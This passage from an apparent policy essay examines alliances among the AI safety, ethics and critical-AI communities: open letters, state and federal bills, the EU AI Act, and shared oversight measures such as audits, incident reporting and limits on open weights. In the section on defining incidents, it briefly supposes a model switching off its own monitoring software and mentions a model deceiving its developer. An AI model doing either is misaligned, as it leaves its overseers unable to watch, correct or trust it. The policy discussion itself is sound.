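In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

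The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign the 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six signers at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership. The chief executive of the Chinese company z.AI did sign. The fifteen signers are a tiny share of the three companies' employees, but this doesn't show that the rest disagreed, because an employee who signs is publicly asking the government to ban the employer's main project.

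*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes a ban on superintelligence in a list of 33 principles, which also cover monopolies, shared prosperity, children's safety, personal data, and legal liability for developers. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute in March 2026, in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. A ban by itself offers little to a union or a parents' group, and the wider list brought in a different set of people. Endorsers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now.

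When a declaration makes many demands, an endorsement is weaker evidence of support for any one of them. A teachers' union that signs mainly to protect children also formally demands a ban on superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute was unusually open about its reservations. In a note beside its name on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it supports the "animating vision" but says that some of the provisions on liability will need more work.

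### A company as the common opponent

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

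Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) summarises three more specific charges from the center: Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic, in its own share prospectus, said it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The institute also quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September that self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". The institute considers this proof of hypocrisy. A defender of the company might say that it at least disclosed the danger, which some of its competitors did not.

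No earlier letter had drawn such a mixed group. The 92 names on the site on the first day include:

- from AI safety, Hendrycks, Roman Yampolskiy, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three leaders of PauseAI groups;
- from AI ethics, Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics;
- from critical AI, Émile Torres, who helped to coin "TESCREAL", and Simone Browne, a scholar of surveillance;
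- from the movement to speed AI up, Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos.

Some of the others, such as Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich, had criticised talk of extinction or research on it. The list that day included no unions and none of the four people who wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

Hendrycks told reporters that the signers "disagree on almost everything", but the statement's wording helped them sign it together. It says that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A safety advocate can read this as a complaint that the company weakened laws that would have bound it, while an accelerationist or open-source developer can read it as a complaint that the company wanted laws at all, to burden its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes a line, "We must curb Anthropic's political influence", that isn't in the published text and may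 come from an earlier draft. The published text asks readers only to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power, without specifying how.

The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By then the statement had over 1,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety called the signers a "rare coalition" in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will do anything else together. At least 19 of the first 92 had already endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, so part of the coalition was not new. But most of the 19 come from AI safety or its usual allies. One of the 19, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also signed FAccT's 2023 statement.

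### State bills

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic harm from AI, had three sponsors, the state's term for outside groups that back a bill and often help write it. They were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on inequality. Encode Justice started in 2020 by opposing the use of risk-scoring algorithms in the state's bail system, a typical AI ethics cause. The bill combined the sponsors' interests. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

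The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women supported the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter for it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and leading venture capitalists opposed it. Several Democrats in Congress also opposed it, including Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley. Lofgren argued that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. This was the distraction argument, and here it supported the position of the largest technology companies.

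The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic refused to back the bill until key provisions were removed. Legislators accepted several of the company's amendments, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Two of the three sponsors returned the next year with SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. The new bill was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and keeps the plan for public computing. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. This is one of the clearest cases of an alliance that survived a defeat, although the sponsors succeeded partly because they asked for less.

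New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Before she signed it, more than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths, sent her a letter asking her not to weaken it. The bill is about catastrophic risks and large models, so it would have done little directly for their families. The letter suggests that child safety campaigners had come to see any law binding AI companies as progress toward their own goals.

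The groups did not always work together, and each community still had its own bill and lead sponsors. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, which safety groups had sponsored, Newsom vetoed two other bills. One, sponsored by the California Labor Federation, would have limited employers' use of automated decisions about workers. The other, whose sponsors included the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, was meant to keep manipulative chatbots away from children.

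### The fight over federal pre-emption

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is a form of *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. More than 140 organisations signed a letter against the provision. Civil rights groups, unions, child safety campaigners, AI safety organisations, Bannon and 40 state attorneys general from both parties also objected. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

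The campaign against the federal moratorium on state AI laws has united the communities better than any other, probably because they didn't have to agree on what states should do. The moratorium threatened laws against deepfakes, biased hiring software and dangerous models all at once, so a civil rights lawyer and a safety researcher could each protect the laws they cared about by defending states' right to regulate AI.

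The coalition then had to oppose pre-emption again. Late in 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a revived push for it, and Congress again declined to act. In December, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the administration later proposed a national framework that would sharply limit them. A spring 2026 letter to Congress, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), opposes both. Its signers want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states can always go further.

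Labour groups led this letter, which is almost entirely about jobs, workplace surveillance and discrimination and doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Yet Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both work on AI safety, signed it alongside the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Data & Society, a research institute that produces much critical work on technology. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress.

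Two months before the late signature on the labour letter, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the teachers' union had endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration, including its ban on superintelligence. Each side had therefore endorsed the other's main demand, which means more than the late signature by itself. Seven of the 42 organisations on the labour letter also endorsed the declaration, and this overlap is better evidence of an alliance than either list alone.

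In October 2026, Politico reported on a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticised the draft for weakening state efforts and offering too little protection against catastrophe. The institute is a party to the dispute, so its summary of expert opinion calls for some caution. A federal bill would test the coalition in a way the moratorium didn't, because members would have to say which state laws they would give up for which federal protections.

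### Separate campaigns for Europe's AI Act

The communities asked for some of the same things in the EU's AI Act without forming an alliance. In November 2021, European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, published a statement with more than 110 organisations. They wanted to ban uses such as biometric mass surveillance, require organisations to assess the effect of risky systems on people's rights, and give people a way to complain. At the same time, the Future of Life Institute was lobbying for the law to cover general-purpose systems, which the Commission's first draft had barely addressed.

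In April 2023, researchers from AI Now, DAIR and the Mozilla Foundation also argued that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. Two weeks earlier, DAIR's founder, Gebru, had rejected the pause letter. The two sides agreed on one of the law's most disputed questions, but mostly kept campaigning separately.

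The final Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Rights groups were less happy with its exceptions for policing, migration and national security. It is hard to say whether a joint campaign would have done better, because lawmakers can be more persuaded by agreement between two groups they know to be at odds than by a single coalition.

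### Which alliances lasted

| Campaign | Main demand | Shared opponent | What happened to the alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Six-month halt in training | None; signers sympathised with developers | Ethics researchers rejected it |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Treat extinction as a priority | None; company heads signed | Its organiser later condemned one of the companies |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Conditional ban | Companies building it | Demand reappeared in the Pro-Human Declaration |
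| Statement on Anthropic, 2026 | Reject the company's bid for power | One company | Too early to tell |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans and shutdown | Large developers and investors | Two of three sponsors went on to SB 53 |
| SB 53 and RAISE, 2025 | Published plans, incident reports | Parts of the industry | Encode and others moved on to federal law |
| Pre-emption, 2025–26 | Keep state laws | Industry lobbyists, then the White House | Has reassembled several times |
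| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Bans, rights and model rules | Industry lobbyists and some governments | Mostly separate campaigns throughout |

A shared opponent seems to help alliances last, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the European campaigners had one too. The American alliances that lasted also had organisations with paid staff who kept meeting the same people at hearings. Encode, the best example, worked with the Future of Life Institute in 2023, sponsored both California bills, and signed both the declaration and the labour letter. Open letters don't create such relationships, because signers never have to speak to each other.

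The alliance with the companies failed most clearly. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety welcomed Amodei's signature, and three years later it was organising against his company. They had agreed that AI might be dangerous but had very different views about who should build it.

### Why a signature is weak evidence

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he had signed the pause letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, gave the usual reason, that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Vardi also signed the Pro-Human Declaration, but readers can't tell from his signature whether he agrees with more of it than he did of the pause letter.

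A list of signatures may be poor evidence of how many signers agree with the whole letter. Suppose an organiser asks 100 people to sign. Twenty agree with nearly all of the text, 60 like only its general direction and 20 reject it. If 80% of the first group sign, 40% of the second and 5% of the third, the letter gets 41 signatures. Only 16 of them, or 39%, come from people who agree with nearly all of it.

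Who signs an open letter depends partly on whom the organiser knows. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers in the weeks before it published the pause letter. Someone whose name is missing may have refused, never received an email, or liked the text but not the people associated with it. Gebru and colleagues objected to the institute itself, so better wording might not have persuaded them to sign.

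Raw signature totals are even less reliable. PC Gamer reports that LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both appeared among the signers of the pause letter before the institute began to verify names. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute now counts 31,810. The Pro-Human Declaration's list of organisations includes a travel website and a Christian school, and several groups appear twice.

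A signature is more informative when the signer has a reason not to sign, as with an employee who opposes an employer or a critic who joins former opponents. Torres had spent years attacking the movement that Soares belongs to, so it is informative that both signed the statement about Anthropic, although this shows a common enemy rather than a change of mind.

### Allies outside the three communities

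Unions, churches and conservative groups have members to represent and aims unrelated to AI. They did not take a side in the quarrel between ethics and safety, and they often mix concerns from both. In April 2026, union leaders appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs". Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, calling the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". A safety researcher could say the same, but the unions asked for a fair rollout that puts workers in charge, which is closer to critical AI.

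These allies bring votes and money that researchers lack, but also affect what a coalition can say. The Pro-Human Declaration has 33 principles, including some on family bonds, religious practice and freedom of speech. None mentions discrimination, the central subject of AI ethics research. There is no evidence that anyone removed it on purpose, but the left and right often mean different things by "biased AI", so it would have been hard to draft a principle on the subject that both the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America could support.

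The labour letter mentions discrimination in its first paragraph and has the support of major civil rights groups, but no prominent conservative organisation signed it. American AI politics therefore has at least two broad coalitions, one that can talk about superintelligence and one that can talk about race. Seven organisations belong to both, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Public Citizen and the teachers' union. Those seven will have to choose if Congress ever offers strict rules for the most powerful models in return for overriding state laws on biased hiring software.

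## Which oversight measures the communities could support together

People who disagree about why AI is dangerous can still support the same law. An *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is agreement on a measure among people who support it for different reasons. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of a statute protecting endangered species. Some people may vote for it out of duty to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

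In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein writes that people who disagree on an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity". Two people with no shared theory of punishment can agree that the speed limit is 60 miles per hour and that a certain driver broke it. People can also agree on an abstraction but disagree on the particulars, as when supporters of racial equality split over affirmative action. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) describes how both kinds of agreement are useful. People can write a constitution by agreeing on phrases such as "freedom of speech", then live under it by agreeing on particular practices.

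However, vague agreements postpone the argument. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing only that rules should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving someone else to decide what those words meant.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They think it fits when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They also use two historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and missed a chance to shape policy. However, Stix and Maas selected these cases, and the treaty also depended on both superpowers wanting it.

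Stix and Maas describe three weaknesses of these agreements. The parties may not discover the limits of their agreement until it breaks down. If they settle on one policy early, they may end a discussion that would have led them to a better one. They may also agree only on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. More detail, such as a certification scheme with named tests, would fix the vagueness, but it also causes these agreements to break down.

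The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a version of this problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules. The blueprint reads as a list of obligations, but some of the most important, including third-party audits and comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, two audits are hard to compare until someone has decided what both must measure.

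### Ten measures

AI safety and critical AI both have organisations that publish detailed policy demands. The positions of AI ethics are harder to identify, because its papers and open statements are a better guide than any one group's platform. Few organisations have a position on all ten measures, so some entries are based on a community's general arguments rather than a formal demand.

| Measure | Supporters and their reasons | Main objections |
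|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Safety: find dangerous abilities. Ethics: find unfair treatment. Critical AI: stop companies grading themselves | Critical AI: audits can make companies look responsible |
| Incident reporting | Safety: early warning. Ethics: accountability. Critical AI: public power | Companies: cost and exposure to lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety: news of lost control. Ethics and critical AI: evidence of hidden harm | Companies: leaked trade secrets |
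| Public disclosure | Safety: governments learn what is coming. Ethics and critical AI: people can contest decisions | Companies: commercial secrecy. Critical AI: too weak alone |
| Liability | Safety: deters recklessness. Ethics: compensates victims. Critical AI: ends special treatment | Developers: discourages innovation |
| Licensing | Safety: permission before building. Critical AI: proof before use | Start-ups and open-source developers: protects large companies |
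| Compute thresholds | Safety: measurable before release | Ethics: small systems also do harm |
| Limits on open weights | Safety: nobody can recall a released model | Open-source developers and some in ethics and critical AI: concentrates control |
| Moratoria | Safety: time for research. Critical AI: protects communities from data centres | Industry and many politicians: rivals would carry on |
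| Bans on uses | Ethics and critical AI: some uses are unacceptable however well they work | Police, security agencies and vendors |

Critical scholars support audits with the most reservations. AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (2025) argues that audits and risk assessments have often strengthened the leading companies, and that they work only under a capable regulator. It still calls for independent testing from data collection to deployment. One of its examples of a conflict of interest is Scale AI, which builds models for the Pentagon and has a $20 million contract for the platform that will assess the accuracy of defence agencies' models.

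Even an independent auditor has to decide what to look for. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalised groups. A change that helps a model pass a safety audit could therefore make it fail a fairness audit.

Whistleblower protection looks easier to agree on. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends it in *Radical Optionality* so that employees can report risks to public safety or national security. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for a programme to report "AI control loss or negligent practices" in its submission on the White House's AI action plan. AI Now also wants people who build AI to hold their employers to account, though mainly by organising together.

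But the Future of Life Institute's submission adds that the programme should encourage AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The institute presumably chose the phrase to appeal to a Republican White House. An ethics researcher could fear that the phrase refers to their own work on fairness, and that the programme would invite complaints about that work.

The communities want disclosures about AI systems to reach different audiences. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules that help governments learn to collect and share information about frontier systems securely. AI Now wants developers to publish details of their training data, and calls transparency "necessary, but never enough". A confidential report to a ministry could satisfy the first recommendation without helping a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them.

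Liability comes closest to Sunstein's model. One of his examples is strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm without proof of fault. Some people support it for efficiency, others for fair distribution or basic rights. The website AI Productivity reports that the Pro-Human Declaration would end liability shields for AI developers and create criminal penalties for executives behind harmful systems. In its online toolkit, the AI Now Institute likewise rejects federal bills that would grant civil immunity. Safety researchers have reason to want more than liability, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

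Licensing can require permission to use an AI system or permission to build one. AI Now's proposal concerns use. It would prohibit large general-purpose models in settings such as power grids and nuclear facilities until they pass traditional safety-engineering tests. The proposed ban on superintelligence concerns building, and would last until scientists and the public agreed to lift it. One agency could handle both kinds of permission, but it wouldn't have the budget to do both well.

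A compute threshold applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model needs its strictest duties if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is easy to check and spares small developers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper that questions the assumption that "more compute equals more capability, and thus more potential harm". Ethics researchers have a simpler objection, which is that a threshold would miss programs that score defendants or screen résumés, because these need very little computation. They could accept a threshold for duties meant to prevent catastrophe if other laws covered smaller systems.

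Safety groups want to stop the training of the most powerful models, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have asked for the option of a slowdown. Critical scholars and local residents are campaigning separately to stop data centres. The AI Now Institute published a toolkit for this in April 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium. Progressives for AI says his bill has almost no chance of passing, and lists the data centres that China and others are building in the meantime.

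Either halt would slow training, so the campaigns could help each other for a while. But a company that paid for its own electricity and gave up its tax breaks would address many of the complaints about the data centre without addressing any about the model. The Future of Life Institute's submission would even give AI companies privileged access to the power grid if they protected their models from foreign theft.

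Bans on particular uses appeal to critical scholars because nobody has to judge how well a company followed a procedure. AI Now's list of uses to ban includes emotion detection, social scoring and the use of surveillance data to set wages. AI Now also describes the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system persistently flagged people of colour as security risks. The Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using the technology for five years.

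Safety researchers have a less obvious reason to oppose biometric surveillance. Stix and Maas argue that tools for steering people's behaviour could let one generation lock in its values permanently. An AI safety group could support a ban for that reason alone, without sharing other groups' views on policing.

### Defining an incident

Suppose that all three communities back a bill saying that developers must report serious incidents. The ethics researchers want accountability and the safety researchers want early warning. Critical scholars want the public to have leverage over companies, which Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls "countervailing power". The drafter then has to decide whether these events count:

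- A video-interview tool gives deaf applicants lower scores. It has not malfunctioned, and it has always worked this way.
- A model doing routine work inside its developer's offices switches off the software that monitors it. Nobody is hurt.
- Hospital software underestimates how sick patients are, so managers assign too few nurses.

The first and last are close to real cases. AI Now cites research on interview software that marks down deaf applicants. It also reports that nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente stopped the rollout of a system that underestimated patients' needs.

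Someone who wants accountability will want reports on the interview tool and the hospital software, which have victims, but may see no point in reporting the office episode. Someone who wants early warning will care most about the office episode and will learn little about future catastrophes from the interview tool. Someone who wants public power may want all three reported, but only if the public can read the reports.

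Lawmakers have already made different choices about which harms to cover. California's SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. The two American documents that Wang compared differ similarly, since the Blueprint dealt with harm in a system's normal operation and SB 1047 dealt partly with malicious users.

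One compromise is to record harms to people in a public register and report near misses confidentially to a regulator. Confidentiality would matter if, for example, a report included details of how a user got past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute has worked on both kinds of reporting. In a 2025 submission, it asked the US standards agency, NIST, to tell companies which security incidents they must always report. The institute says that in March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting AI harms, aimed at companion chatbots.

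Two lists would preserve the agreement, but they would also make it easy for a legislature to pass only part of the bill. Safety groups would have a strong reason to accept an offer to pass only the confidential list, but their partners would have no reason to.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and try to remove its safeguards. People who worry about misuse are therefore concerned that nobody can reverse a release. Others worry about concentrated control, because limiting release leaves the technology with a few companies that can raise prices, change the rules or withdraw it. In a 2025 paper quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Kapoor and two co-authors call open weights "likely essential" as protection against "a reversal in corporate strategy".

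Respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues raised both worries, malicious use more often than concentrated power, though not necessarily about open weights. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked directly about sharing. Of their respondents, 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Reviewing work for possible harm before publication had 59% support, and people who gave AI safety a higher priority were more likely to support this. Models were much weaker then, so these answers are mainly of historical interest.

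In an incompletely theorised agreement, people support the same policy for different reasons. Here their reasons lead to opposite policies, so setting theory aside doesn't help. The parties would have to bargain, and they have some room to do so. Whittlestone and Ovadya, also quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, pointed out in 2019 that the risks depend on what researchers release, when and to whom. A developer could give outside researchers early access, wait for test results and then publish the weights unless the tests found a specific danger.

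The hard part is deciding who runs the tests. If the largest companies do, they can keep out competitors in the name of safety. A public body with its own staff would be less open to that objection, and AI Now already wants enforcement agencies to have such staff. But restricting a model in one country prevents little misuse if an equally capable one is available from another, and it still concentrates control at home. Each side's case therefore depends on what the best models already released can do, which changes every few months.

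The argument for openness also has a gap. In another paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, Varshney warns that open access may be "colonial" if using it costs too much. A hospital gains little power from downloading a model for free if it can't afford the hardware to run it.

### What the papers say about oversight, openness and racing

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for common ground in the 163 papers that do more than ignore the other field. A language model sorted the papers' positions on risks and remedies into 15 themes. These are the figures for the theme that public oversight needs knowledge and enforceable authority:

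| Group of papers | Papers with the theme | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers that bridge the fields | 13 of 38 | 34% |
| Ethics papers that bridge the fields | 1 of 21 | 5% |
| Ethics papers that confront safety | 7 of 26 | 27% |

If the two groups of bridging papers were equally likely to discuss oversight, a gap this wide would appear by chance about 1% of the time. Across 15 themes, however, the chance of finding at least one such gap is around 16%. If the pattern is real, safety researchers who want binding oversight may find more allies among their harshest ethics critics than among the friendliest ethics researchers. This would make sense, because someone who distrusts companies has good reason to want a regulator with legal powers.

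Openness is the only theme whose share differs significantly between modes of engagement. The difference may have little to do with open weights, because the theme also includes malicious attacks on AI systems. These attacks come up in 24% of coexistence papers, 15% of bridging papers and none of the 32 confrontation papers. So critics who attack the other field mostly leave out misuse, and a paper that does so doesn't address the main argument for limiting openness.

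The papers agree more about racing. In each mode, 14% to 16% of them discuss how competition makes safety a collective problem, in which each developer fears being the only one to slow down. These papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate. Doubt about such promises is also the main practical objection to a moratorium.

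Across all themes, the model recorded 1,254 positions. It classed 71% as endorsing a risk or remedy, 26% as accepting it with conditions and only 1.4% as contesting it. These figures may overstate agreement, because researchers mostly write about risks they take seriously and remedies they like. Nobody has checked the coding against an independent reader. Few of the papers discuss specific measures. Going by the published percentages, about 20 discuss independent oversight and audits, nine liability, eight incident reporting and three compute thresholds.

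### The case against coalition

The most serious objection to joint support is that a stronger partner will absorb a weaker one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke another community's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* similarly argues that a weak law can be as harmful as none, because it legitimises what the industry already does. If an ethics group endorses a bill about catastrophes, legislators could then consider AI dealt with and have no time for a bill about discrimination.

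A group can reduce this risk by joining a coalition for one measure at a time and stating in advance what would make it leave. It may not need to join one at all. AI Now opposes a federal law that requires basic disclosure and stops states from going further. Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (2026) rejects federal pre-emption "without meaningful guardrails". The two groups can lobby separately for nearly the same thing, though they might disagree about how strong a federal law would have to be.

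Coalitions can also suppress useful disagreement. Researchers who will soon need a partner's signature may delay publishing a harsh review of the partner's evidence, which removes a check on error. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a shared vocabulary for disagreement so that cooperation does not turn into "false consensus". Sunstein would reply that people can agree on a rule without changing their theories. That is true in principle, and there is some evidence of it in practice. AI Now campaigns for independent testing, but its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, still separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", as the AI Now Institute reported in November 2026. However, AI Now isn't in a formal coalition with the groups she criticises, so her example doesn't show that allies can be as blunt.

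Unequal resources are harder to overcome. The Future of Life Institute describes itself as the world's largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff. In 2026 it brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington for an assembly based on the Pro-Human Declaration. AI Now, by contrast, calls existing efforts to organise workers across the AI supply chain "often underresourced". The group that pays for the lawyers and the venue will usually write the first draft of a joint proposal, and most partners will only amend it.

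Safety groups need the voting members that unions and civil rights groups have, so money is not the only resource that matters. Writing the weaker partners' power into the measure itself protects them better than having a richer partner pay for their lawyers, which would make them dependent on it. AI Now describes a Pennsylvania agreement in which a union local, SEIU 668, won a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. The workers on such a board keep their seats even if the organisations that campaigned for it fall out.
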